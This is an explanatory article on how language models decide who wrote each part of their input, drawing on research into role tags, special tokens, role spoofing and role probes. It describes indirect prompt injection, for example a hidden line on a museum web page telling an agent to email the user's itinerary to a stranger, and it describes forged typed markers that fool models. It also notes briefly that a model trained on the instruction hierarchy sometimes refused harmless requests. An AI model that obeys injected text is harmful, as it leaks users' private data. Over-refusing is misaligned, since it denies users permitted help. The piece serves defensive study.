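# How language models decide who wrote a piece of text: formatting markers, position and writing style

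## How a conversation reaches a language model

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Chat assistants work this way, as do agents, which are models that can call tools such as a web browser or an email program. The sequence mixes text from the company that runs the model, the developer who built the application, the person typing, the web pages and files that tools fetch, and the model's own earlier output. These sources deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, an agent should generally forward an email when the user asks it to, but not when the same request appears partway down a web page. The model therefore needs to work out who wrote each piece of text, and it matters what evidence it uses.

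### One exchange, as messages and as a stream

Suppose a travel assistant has instructions from its developer and two tools, one that fetches web pages and one that sends email. A user asks whether the city museum opens on Mondays. The model writes a few lines of private reasoning, then a call to the first tool with the address of the museum's website. The software around the model runs the call and returns the page, which lists opening hours and ticket prices. Near the bottom, in pale type, the page also contains an instruction to email the user's itinerary to a stranger. The model answers that the museum is closed on Mondays and, if it works as intended, does not send the email.

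The application treats the conversation as a list of messages, each with a few labelled fields. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires every message to have a content field and a role field, which identifies where the message came from. The role is always set by the application, never by the model.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so the software first has to turn the list of messages into one sequence. The rules for doing this are called the model's chat template. The template marks each message with role tags, which are short runs of tokens that open or close the message and name its role.

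OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows a real stream of this kind, for a question about the weather, in a format called Harmony. In that format, the museum exchange would begin with a reserved marker that opens a message, the word "system", a second marker that announces the body, the body itself and a closing marker. The developer's instructions and tool descriptions would follow, wrapped in the same markers, and then the user's question. The input would end with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model would continue from there. It first writes its reasoning, under a label that keeps it out of the user's view, and then the tool call, which ends with its own marker. The software runs the tool, appends the web page as a tool message, opens a new assistant message and feeds the whole sequence back into the model.

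Without the unfinished assistant tag at the end, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The model has only the sequence to go on, both for whose turn it is and for what has already happened. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that deleting a turn from the string deletes the event for the model, and that a rewritten reply becomes the model's new memory. Developers can do this kind of thing in practice, since OpenAI lets them send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated.

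Templates differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but Mistral's template puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr's puts a marker naming the speaker in front of every message. Each model works well only with the format used in its training. OpenAI warns developers that the gpt-oss models will not work correctly without the Harmony format.

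### Special tokens and their typed lookalikes

If role tags were ordinary text, anyone could write a web page containing the characters that close a tool message and open a user message, and the model would receive the same tokens that a real user message produces. Special tokens are meant to prevent this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines them as reserved vocabulary entries whose meaning is structural rather than linguistic.

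The protection works in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. Some numbers don't stand for any piece of ordinary text. The template can insert these numbers directly, but typed text can never produce them if the tokenizer handles it properly. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model's thirteen-character marker for the start of an assistant message is encoded as the single number 32001. When the tokenizer treats the same characters as plain text, it produces six other numbers, so the model receives a different input even though the text looks the same on a screen.

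Tokenizers don't always handle typed markers properly. In Willison's example, the plain encoding call turned the typed characters into the genuine marker, and only an extra option, which Hugging Face added in August 2023, split them up. Willison, who was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, wrote that many implementations got this wrong. His title compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The flaw is an ordinary software bug, and the model cannot make up for it because the forged tag and the real one become identical.

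In many formats, the protection covers only part of the tag. The opening and closing markers are special tokens, but the role name between them is an ordinary word, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. The word "user" on a web page can therefore be the same token as the word "user" in a genuine tag. The special token just before it distinguishes the genuine one. A model that attends closely to that token can't confuse the two, but a model that relies on the general shape of a tag can, and Edelman and colleagues found that typed imitations often fool current models.

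### How roles grew out of a formatting trick

This arrangement began as a workaround by users. Around 2020, a person who sent GPT-3 a simple sum might get another sum back, because the model only continued the text in a plausible way. People learned to type "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it. The model had seen plenty of written dialogue in training, so an answer was the likely continuation after the second label. Ye and colleagues call these labels proto-roles. ChatGPT turned them into tags that software inserted and users could not change.

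When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to developers in March 2023, it published a format called ChatML. Rickard's *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* reproduced the syntax the same day, showing system, user and assistant messages with the boundary markers listed separately from the text. Later roles met specific engineering needs. The tool role began as a way to return the results of simple function calls and came to carry everything an agent reads from outside. The reasoning role gave models a scratchpad, so that training could allow messy exploration there while still rewarding a clean final answer.

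Because of this history, models still treat the old typed labels as signs of who is speaking. Written dialogue with names and colons is still common in the training data, and learning about special tokens doesn't make a model unlearn it.

### The authority of each role

A role indicates where a piece of text came from and how far the model should obey it. The table combines the definitions in OpenAI's specification with the account of the reasoning role in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026).

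| Role | Where the text comes from | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company that runs the model | Above all other messages |
| Developer | The builder of the application | Below system, above user |
| User | The person using the application, or other data the application passes in | The model follows it unless a higher role conflicts |
| Reasoning | The model, before it answers | No separate rank, but the model should trust it and act on its conclusions |
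| Assistant | The model's replies and tool calls | None of its own |
| Tool | Programs: web pages, files, search results | None: information, not orders |

Many models and papers have no developer role and use "system" for the developer's instructions as well.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training models to follow this ordering. They argued that models of the time gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. Under their hierarchy, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. If the instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked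 one, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting text. The trained model was 63% better at defending its system message against extraction. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also sometimes refused harmless requests. For web browsing, they simply treated every instruction on a page as one the model should ignore.

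The ordering has stayed much the same since, with more levels. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives it as system, developer, user, tool. The gpt-oss model card ranks the assistant's own messages above tool outputs, whereas the *Model Spec* gives neither any authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the ranking in the August 2026 revision of the *Spec*. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. Explicit training may not be the only reason models follow such a ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary chat logs and agent transcripts reinforce it, because in them the assistant nearly always does what the system message asks. As a side effect, a wrong label becomes dangerous, because any text inside a privileged tag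 gains influence over the model.

"No authority" is also only a default. A user who tells an agent to follow the set-up steps on a company wiki gives that page some of the user's own authority. Identifying the source of a passage therefore doesn't settle whether a model should act on it, though it's hard to see how a model could reliably make that decision without identifying the source.

Prompt injection attacks this arrangement by getting the model to follow text from a low-authority source as if it had higher authority. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the application's user types it and indirect when it arrives through third-party content, like the pale sentence on the museum's page. Some attackers try to persuade the model to ignore the hierarchy. Others exploit it by disguising their text as a message from someone the model should obey, which Edelman and colleagues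 call role spoofing.

### What the software knows and the model must infer

The serving software can always identify the source of a message because it assembled the input, including the museum's page, which it fetched itself. The model has only the stream and must infer the source of each passage from that. It could do this by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name that follows it. Edelman and colleagues note that a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) needs only two layers to carry out this rule, and real models have dozens. It is still unclear which evidence models actually use, and which they rely on when the tags indicate one source and the wording indicates another.

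The software records who sent each message, but not who wrote each part of it. If a user pastes in an article with a malicious line at the end, the software correctly records all of it as user text. The *Model Spec* treats this as a case of unclear provenance and tells the model to ask before it does anything consequential. The wording is the only evidence of who wrote the line, so a model that ignored it would do worse. Inferring the source from the content is a mistake only when it overrides a tag that already identifies the source.

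A model's behaviour alone is a poor guide to what it has inferred. Suppose the travel assistant ignores the sentence about the itinerary. It may have identified the sentence's true source, in which case rewording the sentence shouldn't change the result. Or it may have recognised a familiar kind of attack, since requests to send private data to strangers are common in safety training, and then a new wording could succeed. Ye and colleagues, who credit this distinction to Wang and colleagues (2025), think current defences rely mostly on memorised attacks. They cite human testers who reach success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. This is good evidence that the models don't identify the source robustly, but weaker evidence that they rely on memorisation, because a persistent attacker would also succeed against a model that tried to identify the source but did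 so unreliably.

An assistant may also resist an injected instruction because it would refuse the same request from its user. Edelman and colleagues checked for this on AgentDojo, a test environment that plants malicious tasks in an agent's tool outputs, by having the user send the same tasks directly. Six recent models carried out between 28.6% (Claude Opus 5) and 66.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) of these tasks. A version of Claude Opus 5 that mistook every injection for a message from its user would therefore still appear to resist about seven in ten. Without this control, raw attack success rates are weak evidence of whether a model recognizes the source of an instruction.

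If the assistant does email the itinerary, the reason is just as unclear. It may have mistaken the sentence for the user's, a mismatch between true and perceived role that Ye and colleagues call role confusion. Or it may have recognized the sentence as web page text and obeyed anyway, which is a failure of the hierarchy. In experiments, moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves the output unchanged, and Ye and colleagues observe that either failure would produce that result. OpenAI adds that a model may also break a high-ranking rule because the rule is too complicated for it to follow. These problems need different remedies, since clearer tags don't help a model that reads the tags correctly and disregards them. Telling the cases apart requires a measure of the perceived role that doesn't depend on whether the model obeyed. Researchers have tried asking the model who sent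 a passage, and they have trained classifiers, called role probes, to infer the perceived role from its internal activations.

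## Three rules that fit the same training data

Edelman and colleagues argue that training need not produce a model that reads role tags correctly, even though this is an easy task for a transformer. Other rules for working out the sender give the same answers on ordinary conversations, so a model that has learned one of them appears to work until an attacker writes text for which the rules give different answers. To make the argument precise, they hand-designed a two-layer transformer that can follow any of three rules, depending on a few numerical settings. They then trained small networks of the same depth to see which rule they would learn.

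### Why the correct rule needs two layers

The correct rule is to read the role word after the latest special token that opens a message. A web page can contain the same role words, so the network has to first check whether each one immediately follows such a token, and then find the latest one that does.

Attention, the operation by which each position in a transformer collects information from earlier positions, can do this in two steps. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which use the same two steps to copy patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. These heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are needed because B and the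 second A share no information at first. One layer has to copy the identity of the first A into B's position before another layer can find B. Role tracking needs the same kind of copy, from the start token to the role word after it.

Real models learn induction heads without any special help, so a lack of capacity can't be what stops them from tracking roles.

### How the hand-built network works

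In the setting that Edelman and colleagues analyse, each message consists of a start token, a role word, a colon, some content and an end token. Messages come from a user, a tool or the model, and every model message follows one from a user or a tool. The task is to identify, at each point in the model's reply, who sent the message before it. Content tokens are drawn at random from a distribution D_user in user messages and a different distribution D_tool in tool messages. An attacker can fill a message with any content, including role words and imitation start tokens, but can't insert real special tokens.

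Every ordinary token has a content score:

ℓ(x) = log( D_user(x) / D_tool(x) )

The score is positive for tokens more common in user messages and negative for tokens more common in tool messages. The first layer averages these scores over nearby tokens. At the start token of the reply, this average, C, summarises the end of the preceding message. The same attention head also records how much each position attends to real and imitation starts. One setting controls how widely the head's attention is spread. A wide spread gives a better average of the content, while a narrow one isolates the preceding token, which shows whether a role word directly follows a start.

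The second layer decides where to look and what to use there. It can look at the reply's start token, which holds C, or at the role word in the previous message's tag, which has a value r of +1 for "user" and −1 for "tool". In simplified form, it computes

z = (1 − w)C + wr

and the answer is "user" if z is positive and "tool" if z is negative. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the role word counts against the content. In the full construction, C and r sit at different positions, and the attention each position receives also scales its contribution. The simple formula gives the right sign if the layer attends equally to both positions and the content score at the role word itself is negligible.

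Suppose a tool message ends with three tokens that an attacker wrote to sound like a user. Two of them are four times as common in user messages as in tool messages, so each scores log 4, or about 1.39. The third is half as common in user messages as in tool messages, so it scores about −0.69. The average is C ≈ 0.69, which points to a user, while the tag gives r = −1. With w = 0.3, z ≈ 0.7 × 0.69 − 0.3 ≈ 0.2, and the network outputs "user". With w = 0.5, z ≈ −0.15, and it outputs "tool". The output changes near w = 0.41, where (1 − w) × 0.69 = w.

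The crossover depends on how good the imitation is. If all three tokens scored 1.39, the crossover would rise to about 0.58, so a network with w = 0.5 that withstood the weaker text would give the wrong answer. Edelman and colleagues prove that when the second layer attends to the role word and gives imitation starts no weight, no wording can change the answer once w exceeds 2M/(1 + 2M), where M is the size of the largest token score in the vocabulary. For M = 1.39, that threshold is about 0.73. A network can therefore use some content evidence and still be completely robust if it gives the tag enough weight.

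### The three rules and where they fail

Three choices of settings turn this network into three different rules:

- **The content rule** sets w to 0 and looks at the summary stored at the reply's start token. It ignores role words as labels.
- **The any-start rule** sets w to 1 and reads the latest user or tool role word that follows a start token, whether that token is real or an imitation.
- **The real-start rule** is the same except that imitation starts count for nothing. This is the correct rule. A single setting, called η, separates it from the any-start rule: η is 1 when imitations count fully and 0 when they don't count.

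The table shows each rule's result when a tool message contains an injection. In a misleading content injection, the message contains text that reads as if a user wrote it. In a fake structure injection, it contains a typed imitation of a new user tag, followed by more text that looks like tool output.

| Rule | Clean conversation | Misleading content | Fake structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
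| Content | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Any start | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Real start | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

An attack that combines both cues defeats both incorrect rules, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one a model uses. It also defeats many mixtures of the two, because the cues agree. By itself, resistance to one kind of cue is weak evidence that a model uses the correct rule. A model using the content rule resists fake structure only because it ignores all tags, including real ones.

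For the two tag-based rules, the entries hold in every conversation up to a chosen maximum length, whatever the attacker writes. The proof gives a position a large bonus, β, if it is a user or tool role word, and another if it comes directly after an accepted start. Only a role word in an accepted tag gets both. A small preference for later positions then selects the latest such tag, and β is large enough that this preference can never make up for a missing bonus. For sequences of 256 tokens, the theorem requires a β above 7,000. These settings make the proof work and are not a guess at what a trained network contains.

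The content rule comes with a weaker guarantee because content is only statistical evidence. On average, ℓ(x) is positive for user text and negative for tool text, but a short message can happen to contain misleading tokens. The theorem shows that the rule is right with high probability if the expected signal from the attended content exceeds the combined effect of other nearby tokens, imperfect retrieval and chance. More text helps only within the window that the first layer averages over. The theorem also applies to attacks, so if the injected tokens come from the user distribution and the condition holds, the rule will very probably output "user".

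### Why clean conversations cannot separate the rules

A clean conversation contains no imitation starts, so changing η doesn't affect any of the hand-built network's internal values or answers on it. More clean data wouldn't help determine η, because the training error doesn't depend on it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, therefore gets no signal about which way to move η.

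The content rule occasionally makes mistakes on clean conversations, mostly on short or ambiguous messages, so clean data slightly favour the tag-based rules. But a network that already has near-perfect accuracy from content has few errors left to learn from.

Many machine learning tasks have this problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and were larger than the moons, so shape, size and location worked equally well for sorting the training pictures and new pictures of the same kind. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned language models used the type of task and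 closeness to the start of the input as stand-ins for role.

It matters whether the correct rule fits the training data as well as the alternatives do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Those marks may reflect information that the rest of the picture lacks, so a classifier that ignored them could do worse on the training data. Role tracking is a more hopeful case because the tag fully determines the role, so a model that used only real tags would lose no accuracy in identifying it. But the training data don't distinguish that model from others that fit equally well, a situation D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

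These results cover what a network could represent and what the data can distinguish. The theorems would hold even if training always found the real-start rule. Edelman and colleagues state that they do not prove that gradient descent selects any of these weights, so they had to run training to see what it does.

### A small network trained in three stages

The toy task keeps the random content but makes the reply depend on the role. The model's replies to users come from one distribution of tokens and its replies to tools from another, so the network must identify who spoke last to predict well. Edelman and colleagues measured which role the network perceived, without asking it, by comparing its predicted next token with the two reply distributions and taking the closer one.

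The training imitates the stages that a real chat model goes through:

1. **Pretraining, 500 steps.** In 90% of the documents, messages run together with no separators or role words. The other 10% have role words and imitation start and end tokens. This corresponds to ordinary text that is mostly free-form, with some written dialogue and other structured data, and no special tokens.
2. **Instruction tuning, 200 steps.** All conversations are clean and use real special tokens. The network learns only from the content of the model's messages.
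3. **Adversarial training, 400 steps.** In half of the documents, a user message has tool-like content or a tool message has user-like content. The correct reply still depends on the true role.

By the end of instruction tuning, the network had near-perfect accuracy on clean conversations and stayed accurate when the structure was fake. It failed when the content was misleading, with or without fake structure. These results match the table's first row. The attention patterns fit too, because the network attended almost entirely to nearby content tokens and ignored the tags when predicting a reply. Someone who tested it only with typed markers at this point would have concluded that it was secure.

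Adversarial training moved the network from the first row of the table to the second. The network now did well on both clean conversations and the misleading content that the training targeted, and its attention had moved from content to the role words at the start of messages. But it treated imitation message starts like real ones. Its accuracy under fake structure went from good to bad, and the combined attack was almost as successful as before.

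Neither instruction tuning nor adversarial training included an imitation start, so neither stage could teach the network to ignore one. Pretraining probably encouraged the network to use the imitation tokens, because they marked real message boundaries in the documents that had any structure. Real models similarly see a lot of labelled dialogue before their first special token.

D'Amour and colleagues found that underspecified training can give different results when only the random starting point changes. The toy networks were more consistent. Edelman and colleagues trained 64 of them from different random seeds and report that many had attention patterns extremely similar to the average. Networks with three layers gave similar results. The any-start rule here seems to have come more from the order and content of the training stages than from chance. If so, commercial models with different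 training could end up with different mixtures of cues, and Edelman and colleagues' tests on such models suggest that they have.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, a simple rule delayed the learning of a better one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on random sequences in which each token depended on the one before it. The networks first learned to predict from how common each token was overall, used that rule for a long time, and then switched abruptly to the correct one. When the researchers changed the data so that overall frequency didn't help prediction, the networks learned the correct rule much faster. The simple rule made more errors than the correct one in the original task, so there was always some pressure to abandon it. That pressure is absent in role tracking because the any-start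 rule makes no errors on clean data or on misleading content.

Image classifiers can also trade one weakness for another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model that relies on several shortcuts, and proves that training it to ignore some of them can lower its accuracy on particular groups of examples, even though accuracy on the worst group never falls. In the toy experiment, the network got worse on fake structure. The combined attack kept fooling it, so the worst case barely improved.

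The toy setting is heavily simplified, with messages made of independently drawn tokens and content that has token frequencies but no meaning. Edelman and colleagues didn't check whether their condition for the content rule holds for the distributions in the experiment. They present the hand-built network as an illustration of how the mechanisms can work rather than as the circuit that training produced.

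### The same test on a large model

To see whether the result carries over, Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, to judge whether a quoted passage came from a tool. They made two versions with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They trained one version on three kinds of misleading content without markers and the other on four kinds of fake structure. They then tested both on new scenarios, a new wording of the question and injection formats that neither version had seen in training, including an imitation of Qwen's own markers. The table shows how often each version identified the source correctly.

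| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of six other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version became very accurate on the kind of attack it was trained on, even in formats it hadn't seen, but learned little or nothing about the other kind. The highest score on the other kind was 36.2%, which came from gains on only a few of the six formats and is still worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The scores of 0% are more informative than scores near 50% would be, because they mean the cue determined the answer every time.

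The version trained on misleading content behaves much like the toy network after adversarial training. The version trained on fake structure rejected all seven imitation formats in the test but got every case with misleading content wrong. A model that followed the real-start rule would have gotten both right, so this one must have learned something narrower. It may have come to treat typed markers as a sign of tool output and otherwise continued to judge by content, though the experiment doesn't test this.

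These results come from one model and one question. The scores measure how Qwen answers when asked about a source, and an agent working on a task might use other cues. Edelman and colleagues also didn't train a version on both kinds of attack, which is the obvious next step for a developer. They accept that such training may entirely stop the attacks they studied, but they question whether it would teach the model the correct rule or just to handle more cases. The version trained on fake structure is a good reason to share that doubt.

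### A failure outside the training distribution

Edelman and colleagues see role confusion as one case of a broader weakness, the failure of models to generalise out of distribution (to inputs unlike their training data). *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of how this can happen even when the right rule is available to the model. It defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input but has a shorter description. Suppose the intended rule accepts any string of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training strings have at most four characters. A rule that accepts only "01" and "0011" fits that data perfectly and may have a shorter description than a rule that counts. If so, a learner that picks the simplest rule that fits the data will reject every longer string it should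 accept.

Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One kind had access to the whole calculation so far, and the other only to the subproblem it was working on. Both were almost perfect on calculations up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On calculations 25% to 50% longer than that, accuracy fell to 24.5% for the model with full access but stayed at 99.3% for the restricted one. They also prove that the first model could have represented the restricted rule with little overhead, but it didn't learn that rule in training.

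A preference for simplicity explains the content rule fairly well. Edelman and colleagues call content arguably the simplest way to track a conversation, and in most of the toy pretraining documents it was the only way. The preference explains the any-start rule less well. In the hand-built network, the any-start and real-start rules are equally complex and differ in the value of one number, so simplicity gives no reason to choose any-start, the wrong rule. Yang and colleagues note that a learner can also settle on a wrong rule when it ties with the right one. In the toy network, the pretraining data, in which typed markers were reliable, probably broke the tie.

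Role tracking also differs from most examples of this failure because attackers can seek out the unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that has learned to detect cows by looking for grass may work well for years, since pictures of cows on beaches are rare. An agent that reads web pages may fail much sooner, because an attacker can search for exactly the inputs on which the learned rule and the correct one disagree. Handling millions of ordinary conversations without a mistake is therefore weak evidence that the agent will withstand such an attack.

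## Reading the perceived role from a model's activations

The toy network's perceived role was easy to read from its replies, because replies to users and replies to tools came from two known distributions. A real assistant's replies aren't so clearly separated, so researchers use role probes to look for the perceived role in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token.

### How a linear probe works

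A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Each layer updates the list with information from earlier tokens, so by the middle of the network the activation for the word "send" reflects the text before it, and perhaps who wrote it. A linear probe tests for such information. Researchers collect activations for tokens whose labels they know, then fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the labels, leaving the model unchanged. They keep the probe simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the label itself, which would reveal little about the model.

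A role probe has a set of weights w_r and a constant b_r for each role r. It turns the weighted sums into probabilities by multinomial logistic regression:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here h is the token's activation and s runs over all the roles the probe covers. Userness is P(user | h). Toolness, CoTness, Systemness and Assistantness are the corresponding probabilities for the tool, reasoning, system and assistant roles. The probabilities always add up to 1, even for text that resembles none of the roles. Scores from probes that cover different sets of roles are therefore not directly comparable.

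### Separating the tag from the style

A probe trained on real conversations, with each token labelled by its role, could learn to rely on either tags or style, just as the toy network could, because both indicate the same role in that data. The probe's accuracy wouldn't show which one it had learned.

Ye and colleagues avoid this by putting the same text under every tag:

1. They take 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma3, two collections of text for pretraining. The passages are ordinary web text, not conversations.
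2. They place each passage in a message of each role, using the model's own role tags. With five roles, this gives 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens.
3. They equalise position. Many reasoning models write a reply only after a closed block of reasoning, so a passage in the assistant role needs such a block in front of it. Ye and colleagues fill the block with random text of varying length, so that the probe can't learn the distance from the block. They put matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.
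4. They keep only the activations of the passage itself and discard those of the filler and the tags. The probe therefore has to learn how a tag changes the text inside it.
5. They fit a separate probe at each layer, and by default report results from the middle of the network.

Each passage occurs equally often under every tag, so its wording, subject and length give no clue to the label.

Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it is accurate on neutral passages held out of training and can also identify roles in real conversations, which it was never trained on. In a short exchange about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, user text averaged 74% Userness, the model's reasoning 85% CoTness and its replies 96% Assistantness. On 200 conversations for each of four models, correctly tagged user text averaged between 84% and almost 100% Userness.

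The second check rules out a probe that works only on web passages. It doesn't show whether the probe responds to tags or style in a conversation, because there the two again indicate the same role. Ye and colleagues separated them by removing or changing the tags. The probe's scores mostly followed the style, so the researchers concluded that a model represents "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing.

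### Probes trained on whole conversations

Edelman and colleagues built a different role probe, for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They generated fake conversations with real role tags, turns in a plausible order, and a tool output after every tool call, but they filled every message with random tokens and gave the tools random names. The probe learns to distinguish tool content from user and assistant content.

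| | Ye and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Web passages | Random tokens |
| Context | A single message | A conversation with several turns |
| Training documents | 1,250 | 86,650 |
| Labels | Up to five roles | Tool or not tool |
| Activations | One layer at a time | All layers together |

Edelman and colleagues call single-message probes inconsistent, based on a comparison of how well probes detect successful role spoofing. They re-created the earlier method with web text and tried well over 100 combinations of layers, roles and other settings for each model. The best combination for Qwen used one late layer and three roles, while the best for Gemma used every layer and all the roles. Both did significantly worse than the conversation probes.

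They credit the improvement to the move from single messages to conversations. That is plausible, since a probe trained on single messages gets no examples of the role changing partway through the input, which is what an injection imitates. But the new probes were also trained on random text and about 70 times as many documents, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. A probe that detects attacks better also isn't necessarily a more faithful measure of what the model perceives, although here there is a second measure to compare it with.

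That measure is the model's own answer. Edelman and colleagues had the user quote part of an earlier message and ask the model about its source. Across 1,000 conversations per condition, both models attributed clean tool outputs correctly every time and misattributed part of every tool output that contained a successful injection. The probes flagged the same cases. When the injection also told the model how to answer questions about sources, Gemma misattributed almost none of the injections and Qwen only 25%, while the probes still flagged all of them. The probes therefore agree with the model's untampered answers and still work when an injection changes those answers. This is good evidence that they measure something close to the perceived role, at least for the kinds of injection tested.

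### A perfect score on nonsense labels

High accuracy alone is much weaker evidence, because a probe will use any consistent difference between the classes. For example, in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) presented each of 120 instructions as coming from a system message, a user, a retrieved document or a stored memory. Leong then trained probes on four open-weight models to identify the source. The probes were between 97.5% and 100% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

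Accuracy at reading the role from the model's activations fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters. With the markers in place, accuracy was already close to perfect after the first layer. Such an early signal probably comes from the formatting, since the model can do little to work out who is speaking in one layer.

Leong then ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The inputs were identical byte for byte, with every token in the same position, except for one metadata field that stated how much authority the text had. Leong measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example from one class above a random example from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes reached about 1, and about 0.5 when the labels were shuffled, which suggests the procedure was sound. But they also reached about 1 when the field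 contained nonsense words that state no authority, so the score shows only that the activations differ when the field differs.

Some of the scores in this test came from memorisation. The 120 examples contained only 60 distinct texts, so the same text could appear in both the training and the test data. Leong trained probes on an arbitrary property, whether the instruction's number was odd or even, and got an AUC of 1.00 on Qwen and 0.93 on Llama. When Leong kept whole instructions out of the training data, these scores fell to 0.56 and 0.60. The scores for the authority words and the nonsense words stayed at 0.99 or above, so the probes could read the field in new examples, whatever it contained.

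In a further experiment, Leong fixed stopping rules in advance. Leong attributed instructions to either the user or a retrieved document, in the first or third person, and kept the role tags the same throughout. The probes identified the source with at least 95% accuracy within each grammatical person. But they were just as accurate at separating two wordings that named the same source, and a probe trained on one grammatical person performed at about chance or worse on the other. Accuracy in the first layer was also high enough to trigger a stopping rule. Leong treats the result as uninterpretable. The probes give no evidence that the models have an abstract representation of the source, but they don't rule one out.

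Leong revised the paper in October 2026 and tells readers not to cite the August version for its headline results. The controls above are good reason to be somewhat suspicious of any claim based on probe accuracy that a model "knows" where text came from.

Probes that detect injections have similar problems. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, describe work by Fomin in which probes learned to recognise the dataset a prompt came from and did much worse on datasets left out of training. They also describe how Li and colleagues could explain one probe's high score by length, position or surface appearance. Ye and colleagues' design handles these problems well during training, because all the roles share the same passages and the filler equalises position. But it doesn't guarantee that only the tag affects the score when the probe is used on other text.

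### Information that a role score can miss

Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates. A user tag adds (1, 1) to the activation, and a tool tag subtracts (1, 1). A user-like style adds (3, 0), and a tool-like style subtracts (3, 0). Neutral web text has neither style, so if a probe is trained on such text inside user and tool tags, it can only learn the effect of the tags. It learns to add the two coordinates and classify the text as "user" if the sum is positive.

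If a tool message contains user-like text, the activation is (3, 0) − (1, 1) = (2, −1). The coordinates sum to 1, so the probe classifies the text as "user". The second coordinate is still −1, which correctly identifies the tool tag, because style never affects that coordinate. The probe gets the role wrong because nothing in its training data penalised it for using the first coordinate, which style also affects. A probe trained on both styles under both tags would learn to rely on the second coordinate.

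Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so they have plenty of room to hold information about the tag that the probe doesn't read. Ye and colleagues qualify their claim in the same way in a footnote, where they write that tags and style are the same "up to overlapping linear projections". They also checked every layer and found none where the tags went back to determining the score. But the probes at each layer had the same kind of training, so they could all miss the same information. High Userness for text in a tool message therefore shows that the text looks like user text along the probe's direction, but the model may still represent the tag elsewhere in its activations.

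The model's behaviour depends on which of these coordinates the later layers use, and a probe can't determine that. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example from outside role tracking, in which a small model, OLMo-2-1B, predicts a sequence produced by a process with hidden states. A linear probe recovered the ideal estimate of the hidden state very accurately. But intervening on that estimate had no effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation.

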